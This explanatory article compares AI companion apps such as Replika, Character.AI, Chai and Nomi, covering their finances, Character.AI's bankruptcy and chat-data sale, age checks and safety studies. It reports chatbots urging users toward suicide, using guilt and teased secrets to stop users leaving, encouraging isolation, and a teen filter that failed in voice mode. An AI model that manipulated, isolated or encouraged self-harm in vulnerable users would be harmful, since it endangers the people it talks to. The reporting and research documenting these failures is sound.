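# Replika compared with Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and other AI companion apps

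## What do Replika and its rivals sell, and how large is each?

The main product of an AI companion app is a continuing relationship with an artificial character. The user writes or talks to the character, a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) writes the replies, and the app stores enough of the past conversation for the character to refer back to it. The character may play a friend, a romantic partner, a mentor or a cartoon character. People also use general assistants like ChatGPT for company, but companion apps offer little else. Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka Inc. opened to the public in 2017, is one of the oldest still running. Its best-known competitors are Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Kindroid.

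The apps come in two designs. Replika, Nomi and Kindroid sell a lasting partner that belongs to one user, who chooses its name, face and temperament and builds up a shared history with it over months. Character.AI and Chai let users chat with characters made by other people on the platform. A user writes a character and publishes it, as Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

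This difference shapes how the companies earn money. Someone attached to a single partner has a reason to pay every month to keep it. A library draws many more people, but most of them pay nothing, and every message they send uses the company's computing time. *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, investor research from Sacra, reports that Replika has far fewer users than Character.AI but earns more from each because it relies more on subscriptions.

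It also affects who is responsible for a character's behavior. Luka's staff decide what a new Replika is like. On Character.AI, another user may have written the persona, and the company can blame that user if the persona turns out to be harmful or to infringe a copyright. That defense is limited, because the company's model writes every reply and the company decides which characters stay up. When fans made chatbots of Disney's characters, Disney sent its cease-and-desist letter to Character.AI rather than to the fans.

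### The companies

Eugenia Kuyda co-founded Luka, the company that makes Replika. After a close friend died, Kuyda trained a memorial chatbot on the friend's old text messages, and later built Replika. Dmytro Klochko had taken over as Replika's chief executive by 2025, and Kuyda now leads Wabi, a startup whose users make small apps by describing them. Replika is free to try, and Luka earns its money from a subscription, about $70 a year in 2023, that adds features such as voice calls and a romantic relationship.

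Nomi comes from Glimpse AI, which Alex Cardinell founded and runs. Nomi launched in 2023, as did Kindroid, an app from a small company led by Jerry Meng. Both apps depend on subscriptions, and a Nomi subscription cost about $16 a month in 2025.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in November 2021. According to Contrary Research, the two had worked on Google's LaMDA conversational models and left out of frustration that Google would not release the models. Google rehired both in August 2024 as part of a licensing deal. Colin Adams, a restructuring adviser, is now Character Technologies' chief executive. Premium features such as voice calls cost $9.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

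William Beauchamp founded and runs Chai Research. Its app, Chai, has the same library design as Character.AI and also sells subscriptions. Sacra estimates Chai's annual recurring revenue at about $40 million, from more than 10 million users, and attributes part of this to small in-house models that are cheap to run.

Several other large apps compete for the same users. Talkie, from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, and PolyBuzz offer libraries of characters. The South Korean app LoveyDovey specializes in romance, and Meta lets people create and chat with AI characters inside Instagram and its messaging apps.

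### Comparing their sizes

No single measure covers all of these companies. Luka publishes a count of registered users, while outside firms such as Sensor Tower, which tracks app stores, estimate downloads. Better information is now available for Character.AI because Adams had to describe the business under oath in October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), written for the trade site PPC Land, reviews that declaration.

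| App | Figure | What it counts | Date and origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | over 42 million | registered users | undated, Luka's own count |
| Character.AI | about 163 million | current and past users | October 2026, court filing, via Rijo |
| Character.AI | about 12 million | monthly users | October 2026, sworn declaration, via Rijo |
| Character.AI | 20 million | monthly users | February 2025, PYMNTS |
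| Character.AI | 51 million | downloads | early 2025, Sensor Tower |
| Chai | over 10 million | users, period not specified | undated, Sacra |
| Nomi | 120,000 | downloads | early 2025, Sensor Tower |

The second column can't be used to rank the apps because its figures measure different things. Registered users include everyone who ever opened an account, even those who soon left. Downloads exclude people who only use the website and include people who quickly deleted the app. Monthly users are people who used the service in a given month. These measures can differ widely. By Character.AI's own figures, about one in fourteen of its current and past users is active in a given month. At that rate, Replika's 42 million registered users would include about 3 million monthly users, though the products are so different that there is no particular reason to assume the same rate.

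Character.AI has had 163 million users over its lifetime, roughly four times the 42 million people who have registered with Replika. These figures are not strictly equivalent, but they are the closest to a fair comparison. Nomi is far smaller than either.

The 12 million figure also deserves more weight than the widely repeated 20 million, because it is more recent and Adams swore to it. It is less clear whether Character.AI lost 8 million monthly users in between. The company closed open-ended chat to users under 18 in November 2025, which must have driven some away, but Rijo notes that Adams did not say whether the 12 million dates from before or after that change.

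Revenue is even harder to compare. Luka, Chai Research, Glimpse AI and Kindroid are private companies with no general duty to publish accounts, so outsiders rely on estimates like Sacra's. Companion apps as a whole took in $150 million on mobile in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure for the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Character.AI, which has the largest audience in the table, went bankrupt that October.

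### Character.AI's finances

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it handles its debts or, in this case, its sale.

Computing was Character.AI's largest expense, at $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from Adams's declaration. From January through August 2026, the bill was $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. The company reduced the bill by moving to cheaper chips, cutting staff, and adapting other firms' openly released models instead of building its own. Sacra adds that a technical change in January 2026 halved the cost of each token, the fragment of text used to price language models.

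Revenue rose in the meantime. Subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million in July 2025, its first full month, to $2.5 million in August 2026. Total revenue that month was $5.3 million, the company's highest ever. The company still had an operating loss of $8–9 million that month, which it described as an improvement.

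So in its best month Character.AI earned less than it spent on computing alone in an average month of its cheapest year. Spread over 12 million monthly users, that is about 44 cents of revenue per person against 58 cents of computing. The product's popularity made this worse. Active users spent an average of about two hours a day on the platform, by Adams's account, and very few of them paid. At the list price of $9.99, $2.8 million corresponds to some 280,000 subscribers, or a little over 2% of monthly users. (Adams gave no subscriber count, and discounts would change the sum.)

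### Did lawsuits or running costs sink the company?

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the Character.AI Team attributed the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." By then the company had settled several lawsuits from families, including one by the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024, but it still faced suits from states.

Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, attributes the bankruptcy mainly to running costs. Koebler reads the filings as showing that legal costs contributed, but that the business was "wildly unsustainable" even without them. Staff cost $19.7 million over the first eight months of 2026, or about $2.5 million a month. With the $7 million a month for computing, the company was spending around $9.5 million a month before legal and advertising costs, while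 its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million.

Legal bills may still have been large. Rijo puts computing at 45% of costs. If that share holds for the same eight months, the company spent about $125 million in total, including some $49 million on everything other than computing and staff, such as lawyers, settlements and marketing. But Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, found in another court paper that insurers repaid part of the settlement money, and legal bills alone cannot plausibly explain the company's losses.

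Unlike many AI companies that lose money every month, Character.AI could not find investors to cover its losses. In August 2025 it hired an investment bank, which approached about 28 possible buyers and backers over the following year and received one proposal, which the company judged unusable. Adam Dunayer, the banker who took over the search, told the court that the consistent feedback was that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great." Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, points out that the company's advisers had not blamed legal exposure for the lack of buyers in any earlier filing.

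I would not take that explanation entirely at face value.

Dunayer was arguing for a short auction, which is easier to justify if a long search has already failed, and an investor who dislikes a company's margins may find it more polite to mention its lawsuits. But the company's bank balance somewhat supports the account. It had about $59.4 million at filing, enough to cover roughly seven months of losses at the August rate. It could still pay its bills when it filed, but it had no one left to ask for more money.

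Character.AI probably needed outside funding to cover its running costs, then lost it because the lawsuits scared funders away. Chai's revenue per user looks broadly similar to Character.AI's, though the two counts of users may not match. Chai earns about $4 a year per user on Sacra's figures, and Character.AI's August revenue works out to about $5.30 a year per monthly user. The obvious difference between the companies is that Chai uses cheaper models, which suggests that a company can afford to run a library of user-made characters if it keeps its computing costs down.

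### The auction

Two buyers divided what was left of the company. Before the filing, Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property, and it paid $7.5 million of that in advance. Of the company's 86 full-time employees at the end of September, 66 accepted jobs at Disney. By mid-October the company had 18 people on its payroll, six of them on the safety team.

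Disney did not want the app, and Character.AI warned that it would shut the platform down if nobody else wanted it. On November 14 it named an opening bidder for the rest of the business, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

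The auction on December 1 pushed the price up. Smirks and Pangs won the brand, website, apps and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration," according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Immersive Holdings LLC is the backup bidder if the sale falls through.

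As of December 5, 2026, neither sale is final. Judge Brendan Shannon has set a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close both sales around December 31.

### The dispute over users' chats

The business that Smirks and Pangs wants to buy includes what users typed. Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, have objected. They count more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The records include sexual exchanges and conversations about self-harm with "therapist" characters, along with IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI gave users it had flagged, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. The attorneys general also cite the company's privacy policy, which told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

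Much of their case rests on the sale contract. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any sale. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's template contract contained none of them. The version that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 included statements by Character.AI about user consent, age checks and minors, but those expire when the sale closes. It also requires a court order that lets the chats move without asking users again and frees the buyer from liability for anything that happened in them before closing, according to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after closing. In Duncan (2026), *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private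 Chats*, the Oregon attorney general's office objected that the buyer would not even have to honor a user's request to delete data.

The company replied on December 2, when it announced the auction result, and denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the platform running, and that the chats have to move so people can keep their characters and histories. It added that no accounts or data from users under 18 would transfer.

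If the final contract contains that exclusion, it addresses the states' most alarming point. The sale would still include about 19 million adult accounts, whose owners relied on the same privacy policy. The exclusion also depends on Character.AI knowing which users are minors. A 13-year-old who gave a false birth date is not counted among the 2.1 million, and the account will be transferred with the adults' unless a later age check caught it. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the company may have built its models from data it had no right to collect, and asks the court to pause the sale until someone establishes how it trained them. Excluding children's accounts would not remove anything the models had already learned from their chats.

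The company has a point about continuity. Someone who has talked to the same character every day for two years mostly values that history, and would lose it in a sale that left it out. Users could be asked to consent before their chats move, but the signed contract doesn't allow the sale to depend on their consent.

The court has ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Shannon could write privacy duties into the order approving the sale. But under the November contract, the order may not impose obligations that Smirks and Pangs has not accepted, so a judge who insists on strict terms risks losing the buyer.

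## What does each app allow, and how does it keep children out?

Replika and Nomi are for adults only, and since November 2025 Character.AI has allowed only adults to use open-ended chat, meaning free conversation with a character. Companies can enforce such a limit with an age gate, which asks for a birth date and trusts the answer, or with age assurance, which checks or estimates the user's age, for example from a selfie or an identity document. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, describes apps such as Chai, Nomi and Replika as relying on self-reported ages, which lets younger people in easily. Replika and Character.AI now also use age assurance, but not on every user.

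### Replika

Luka used to offer paying users erotic roleplay, sexual conversation in which the chatbot plays a partner. It removed the feature in early February 2023, around the time the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, acted against the app. According to PC Gamer, Luka said it had never intended Replika for sexually explicit content. Users had reason to be surprised, since a subscription let them make the character a romantic partner. Roughly half of all users had given their Replika that role, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026).

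Many Replika users reacted to the tightened filter as if someone had died. In a Reddit community of 60,000 members, people called their partners "lobotomized" and themselves heartbroken, and some reported suicidal thoughts. Others said the relationship had been a mental health lifeline. People who post on such a forum are usually the most attached, so their posts can't show how common this distress was among Replika's millions of users. But they do show that tightening a filter can hurt people who think of the character as a partner.

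In late March 2023, Luka restored erotic roleplay for users who had signed up before February 1, but not for newer users. By August 2026, access depended on payment rather than sign-up date. According to a guide for parents from the phone company Vodafone, filters block adult content in the free version, while the romantic partner setting allows adult-themed roleplay. A presentation by Robb correctly lists Replika as having removed explicit features in 2023 but leaves out their return.

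As of November 2026, Replika's *Privacy Policy* sets the minimum age at 18, or higher where adulthood starts later. Luka asks for a birth date at sign-up and may also require an age check where the law demands one or where it has reason to doubt the stated age. The user then takes a selfie, which software analyzes on the phone if possible, or submits an identity document to an outside firm, Incode. Luka receives only an age band and the time of the check, and promises that the images will be deleted within 24 hours. If it finds that a user is under 18, it blocks the user and deletes the account.

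A 15-year-old who enters a false birth date and gives Luka no reason for suspicion may therefore never have their age checked. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, told schools in August 2026 that Replika had no age verification and that users could easily fake their age, although the app's App Store listing already included age assurance among its controls in April. Hwb was most likely describing the birth date screen, which is what most users see.

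Luka uses automated systems, and human reviewers where necessary, to look for messages that suggest a self-harm crisis. The app can then show safety resources. The policy also mentions filters on what a Replika may say, but does not list what they block.

Some of Luka's policy is hard to reconcile with its product. The company tells users not to share information about their health or sex life, but it sells a romantic AI partner that remembers what they say. It also says Replika is not a health service, although the App Store lists the app under Health & Fitness.

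### Character.AI

Character.AI's written rule on sex is much stricter than Replika's. Its community guidelines ban all sexually explicit content, pornography and nudity, for adults as well as minors, according to *Prohibited Content*, a May 2026 record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The guidelines cover both users' conduct and the characters they create. For serious violations, the company can permanently close an account and report its owner to the police.

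Character.AI used to accept users from the age of 13, though Hwb's guide for Wales gives 16 as the minimum. In 2024 the company moved everyone under 18 to a separate model. It built this model to avoid romantic or suggestive exchanges and added a stronger filter on what teenagers typed, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. It also stopped them from editing a character's replies. A language model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far, so a user who rewrites one reply to be sexual can make later replies sexual too. If a conversation turned to suicide or self-harm, the app showed a link to a crisis line.

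These protections were unreliable. Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) posed as teenagers, with guidance from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation. The teen model refused many of their typed requests. But when some testers switched to voice mode, the restrictions seemed to disappear, and one character joined in a sexual conversation with a tester who had given their age as 14. Teenagers could also avoid the teen model by lying about their age, which the company did not check at the time.

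On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit in stages until the full ban on November 25. Explaining the decision in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly." Better filters would not address any harm from the relationship itself.

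On paper, Replika and Nomi were already stricter than Character.AI because they excluded minors entirely, although Character.AI called these steps more conservative than those of its peers. It closed one feature to teenagers but let them keep their accounts, which they can still use to make videos, stories and streams (Fortune, 2025). This helps explain why the state attorneys general still found so many minors' accounts a year later. The ban was unusual because the company tried to find minors who had not admitted their age.

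It also gave teenagers four weeks' notice, which Luka had not given its users in 2023. The California Department of Public Health still expected some young people to find the loss disruptive and publicized mental health services for them before the cutoff.

To find minors, Character.AI built a model that estimates each user's age. According to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, the model uses the kinds of characters a person chooses to talk to, along with other data from the site and from third parties. Most adults never have to prove their age, but those the model misclassifies as minors can do so through Persona, an outside verification firm. Persona keeps identity documents for a week, and Character.AI never sees them, according to PiunikaWeb.

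Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages. The early rollout justified those questions. Age verification was available only in the United States on the day the ban took effect, and PiunikaWeb found adults whom the system had flagged as minors. They had no way to show identification and could only write to customer support. Teenagers mistaken for adults are harder to notice because they have no reason to complain. The system also has difficulty catching users who lied about their birth date and talk to the same characters as adults do.

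In 2026 the company added measures to direct users to support if they mention suicide or self-harm, and increased its monitoring of conversations, according to Giella. Character Technologies set all of these rules, and Smirks and Pangs could change them if its purchase goes through.

### Nomi

Glimpse AI takes a different view of filters. Users of its Nomi app can choose personality traits for their character, including "sexually open," and fans praise the app for its unfiltered conversations. In February 2025, *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025) reported an example of what that freedom can lead to. A Nomi chatbot gave suicide instructions to Al Nowatzki, a podcaster who tests the limits of chatbots and was not suicidal.

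Nowatzki had spent five months talking to a Nomi girlfriend called Erin. He had deliberately made their story absurd, telling Erin that another woman had killed her and then asking her to speak to him from the afterlife. When he said he wanted to join her, she encouraged him to kill himself and gave explicit instructions.

Erin was playing a ghost in a story Nowatzki had written, which could have influenced her replies, so he repeated the test with a new character on default settings and without the story. The new character suggested suicide within six prompts. He had also turned on a feature that lets characters write first, and the next day he found two messages urging him to go through with it. These messages are the most worrying part of the test, because a person in real danger would have received them after closing the app.

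Nowatzki asked Glimpse AI to stop characters whenever suicide came up, or at least to show a crisis line number. A support worker replied that the company did not want to "put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts," though it took suicide awareness seriously. A company representative later told Guo that blocking words and refusing outright have severe consequences, and that Glimpse AI instead teaches its AI to listen and care about the user.

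This argument has some merit. A person who confides in a companion and gets a canned refusal may feel rejected at the worst moment, and Replika's 2023 change showed how strongly users can react when a companion suddenly turns cold. But Nowatzki asked, at minimum, for the reply to include a phone number, which would not have blocked anything. Glimpse AI did not tell Guo whether it lets characters discuss suicide or what other safeguards it has. Users had been reporting similar conversations on the company's Discord server since 2023.

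One determined tester's conversations with two characters can't show how often this happens. Raffaele Ciriello, a researcher at the University of Sydney, later found that the problem went beyond suicide. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1041*, a collection of reports on Nomi's failures, records that characters also encouraged terrorism, hate speech and sexual violence, including against underage personas. It doesn't count conversations, so it gives no rate either. The database separately lists an allegation from September 2025 that a Nomi character told an Australian user to stab his father. If that account is accurate, any changes Glimpse AI made after February had not solved the problem.

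### Testing the apps side by side

Common Sense Media tested Character.AI, Nomi and Replika for *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) and concluded that nobody under 18 should use any of them. Its testers found it easy to get past the age gates and to draw the characters into sexual exchanges. They also received dangerous advice, including suggestions to harm themselves or others. These results show what a curious teenager could find in April 2025. They can't be used to rank the three apps, because the testers were looking for failures and did not publish failure rates.

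Two other studies do include counts. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a character and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. Two people then judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative. A reply counted if, for example, the character made the user feel guilty for going or hinted at a secret it was about to share.

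PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The gap between Replika and Character.AI could be due to chance in samples of 200, but Chai's rate is clearly lower than both. The researchers reached Chai through its programming interface, which may not behave exactly like the app.

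The tactics keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,161 US adults chatted with a custom-built companion, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one copied from the apps. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after the neutral farewell, compared with 3.6 when the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say. Curiosity explained much of that effect, and enjoyment explained none.

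The audit can't establish that any company designed these replies. A model trained on fiction and online chat could produce a clingy goodbye without anyone intending it. But Flourish's result shows that such replies are avoidable, and a company that leaves them in still benefits from the longer sessions. The test conversations were also very short, so the audit doesn't show how a Replika behaves toward someone who has talked to it for a year.

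In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) studied more dangerous conversations. They created nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, an eating disorder or the misogynistic outlook of the incel community. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played these users in 25 risky scenarios, after some small talk. GPT-5 then labeled 15.2% of 1,674 Replika replies as harmful, and 35.7% of Character.AI's replies in 1,586 exchanges.

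Replika handled talk of suicide much better than several other dangers. None of its replies to a depressed user's active suicidal thoughts counted as harmful, and only 6.2% did when the user mentioned passive ones. But the rate was 46.9% when a depressed user withdrew from other people, in part because Replika gave replies like "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." It was 56.2% when a traumatized user talked about drinking or drugs, and 62.5% in two of the eating disorder scenarios. Over 90% of Replika's replies supported or echoed what the user had just said. When the user had just said they intended to do something risky, 71.8% of those replies were harmful.

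The figures for single scenarios are rough because each is based on at most about 30 replies. The overall rates depend on GPT-5's judgment, which matched human reviewers on 86.8% of the Replika exchanges they checked. With that many errors, Replika's true rate could be well above or below 15.2%. These errors are less likely to explain the 20-point gap between the apps, unless GPT-5 made very different mistakes on Character.AI's replies. The researchers used paid Replika accounts in romantic mode, so the result may not hold for the free version. On Character.AI, the result may also depend on which user-made character replies.

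The study is the best available evidence that Replika handles vulnerable adults more safely than Character.AI. It can't show whether either app still behaves this way, because both companies can change their models at any time. Neither of the two counting studies included Nomi or Kindroid.

| App | Written rules and age checks | Tested behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 18+; birth date, plus a selfie or ID check in some cases; adult roleplay in paid romantic mode; crisis resources | Manipulative replies to 31% of goodbyes (De Freitas and colleagues); 15.2% of replies harmful in risky scenarios (Juneja and Lomidze) |
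| Character.AI | Open-ended chat 18+; age-estimating model, then Persona; no explicit sexual content; crisis-line link | Manipulative replies to 26.5% of goodbyes; 35.7% of replies harmful in risky scenarios; teen limits failed in voice mode before the ban (Common Sense Media) |
| Nomi | Adults only, self-reported age in 2025; sexual personality traits available; no stated rule on suicide talk in reply to Guo | Two characters urged suicide in early 2025; testers easily obtained sexual exchanges |
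| Chai | Self-reported age in 2025 | Manipulative replies to 13.5% of goodbyes |

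## Did deaths linked to Chai and Character.AI bring scrutiny on Replika?

Much of the political concern about AI companion apps goes back to two suicides, one by a Belgian man who used Chai and one by an American boy who used Character.AI. Press accounts don't connect either death to Replika, but its maker, Luka, has since faced a complaint to a US regulator and letters from senators and state attorneys general. The boy's death helped prompt some of this scrutiny, though Replika was in trouble with a regulator before either case became public.

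### The Belgian case

The first death became public in March 2023, when the Belgian newspaper La Libre published *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*, an interview with the man's widow. The press calls them Pierre and Claire, which are not their real names. Pierre was in his thirties, worked as a healthcare researcher and had two young children. For six weeks before his death, he talked to a Chai character named Eliza. According to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, Claire compared Eliza to a drug he couldn't live without and was convinced that he would still be alive if not for the chatbot.

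Pierre had a history of psychological problems before those six weeks, according to De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023). About two years earlier, he had become very worried about the climate. He withdrew from his family and came to believe that only technology and AI could prevent disaster.

Claire found the conversations after Pierre's death and shared them with La Libre. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reports that Eliza had told Pierre his wife and children were dead. It also wrote, "I feel that you love me more than her," and promised that they would live together in paradise. Pierre asked whether Eliza would save the planet if he killed himself, and the chatbot seems to have encouraged him.

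The chats are good evidence of how the chatbot behaved. It professed love and jealousy, went along with his delusions, and failed to discourage him when he talked openly about dying. But the chats can't show that he would have lived without it. He was isolated and frightened before he opened the app, and he may have used it more as his condition worsened, so the heavy use could be partly a symptom. His fears may also have drawn him to Eliza, and its replies may then have deepened them. Claire's judgment deserves weight because she watched this happen, but she couldn't know what he would have done without the chatbot.

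Chai's founders built Eliza's model on GPT-J, a free model from the research group EleutherAI. Thomas Rialan, who co-founded Chai Research with William Beauchamp, told Vice that it would be wrong to blame GPT-J, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Users had made several characters named Eliza in addition to the company's default one, so another user may have written the persona that Pierre talked to. By Rialan's account, though, its emotional manner came from Chai's training.

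Beauchamp said staff had "worked around the clock" to add a crisis message that would appear under a conversation when a user raised something unsafe. Vice's journalists then tested the app and still obtained dangerous information about suicide when they asked for it.

A reporter for De Standaard had run a different test, creating a Chai character and pretending to be depressed. The character tried to cheer the reporter up a few times, but soon wrote, "If you want to die, go ahead." No warning appeared. The newspaper sent Rialan a screenshot, and he replied that the chatbots were meant to be friends and that the company was a very small team working hard on safety. A few days later he sent a picture of the new crisis message.

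De Standaard's test therefore shows why Chai needed a crisis message, but only Vice's test shows the message failing. Vice's journalists explicitly asked for help with suicide, which most users in distress might not do. Still, explicit requests should be the easiest for a safety feature to catch.

### Sewell Setzer III and his mother's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. His mental health soon declined severely, according to the lawsuit described in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed the suit in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after his death. She alleged that a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. In their last exchange, the chatbot told him it loved him and urged him to come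 home to it, according to legal filings cited in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025).

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her claims included wrongful death, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and product liability, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The product liability claim has the widest implications for other companion apps. It treats the app as a product, so Garcia had to show that its design was defective, but not that anyone at the company meant to hurt her son.

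The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, arguing that it protects a chatbot's output and that holding them liable would have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry. For decades, courts have used the First Amendment to reject similar claims against other media, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* by FIRE, a free speech group. Character.AI also pointed to its safety features, including suicide-prevention resources it had announced the day Garcia sued.

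On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case against Character.AI continue. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage," but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive that output. She dismissed the emotional distress claim, according to Futurism, but kept the claims against Google, which said it had not designed or managed the app. For product liability, she treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app."

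FIRE called Conway's free speech analysis cursory. She did leave the main question open, and her distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to a chatbot. A character professes love to a 14-year-old in words, but those words come from a model that a company trained. Rialan's remark about Chai suggests how a plaintiff might answer the free speech defense. If a company trains its model to be more emotional, the emotional tone is arguably part of the design.

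Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges do when a defendant asks for an early dismissal, so she did not decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. A jury is now unlikely to decide that either, because Garcia reached a confidential settlement in principle with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026.

### The complaint against Luka

The clearest connection between Setzer's death and Luka is the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group. The group's Meetali Jain represents Garcia and other plaintiffs suing Character.AI. In January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, the group and two youth organizations, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, to investigate Luka. The group wrote in its announcement, *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*,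 that this work "builds off" its Character.AI lawsuit.

In their complaint, the three groups allege that Luka's advertising promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misrepresented scientific studies, and made unsupported claims about Replika's value for learning languages and managing money. They also accuse Luka of inventing testimonials and attaching real people's social media handles to make them look genuine. They say some of the ads were aimed at teenagers, although Replika is for adults.

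The rest concerns the app itself. The groups argue that Luka makes its chatbots seem as human as possible so that users become dependent on them and spend more. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) gives two examples. A Replika sends a blurred "romantic" picture, and tapping it brings up an offer to buy the premium version. Replikas also suggest upgrading during emotionally or sexually charged moments.

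The allegations concern Luka's own ads and sales methods and don't depend on anything that happened at Character.AI, though the lawsuit against Character.AI helps explain why these lawyers turned to Luka when they did. Some should be easy to check, such as those about whether testimonials came from real customers. The claim that Replika's design makes people dependent is harder to prove, but De Freitas and colleagues later found that Replika responded manipulatively to 31% of goodbyes, which lends the claim some support.

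Luka did not answer Chow's requests for comment. Kuyda had responded to some earlier criticism of Replika in 2024 by telling the Washington Post that nobody can account for everything people say in a chat, and that the technology had become much better. That is a reasonable reply to complaints about stray harmful messages, but it doesn't address advertisements or offers to upgrade, which a company can control much more directly.

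Chow doubted that the FTC would act. Its new chair, Andrew Ferguson, had argued in 2024 that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses." The FTC did open an inquiry in September 2025, demanding information from seven companies about how they build, test and profit from chatbots. Tech Policy Press (2025) names six: Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI, Snap and xAI. The seventh was Instagram, which Meta owns. The FTC left out Luka, even though it had received a detailed complaint about the company eight months earlier.

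### Letters from senators and attorneys general

On April 2, 2025, Senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch wrote to the heads of Character Technologies, Chai Research and Luka. In the copy addressed to Beauchamp (Senator Alex Padilla, 2025), they began with the suicide of a 14-year-old boy and added that at least two people had died by suicide since 2023 after long conversations with chatbots. They didn't name the second person, but Pierre's death fits the description.

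The senators asked each company what safety measures it had introduced and when, and whether it had tested them. They also asked what data its models were trained on, how many people worked on safety, and how it looked after staff who handle disturbing material.

The senators' letter is the best example of deaths linked to rival apps bringing attention to Luka, but the deaths were not the only reason for it. Senator Peter Welch's announcement, *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (2025), also mentions recent consumer protection complaints against Chai and Replika. If the senators had the January complaint in mind, that reason also came partly from Garcia's lawyers. Luka and Chai Research did not respond when CNN asked about the letter, while Character.AI said it was in contact with both senators' offices, according to Futurism.

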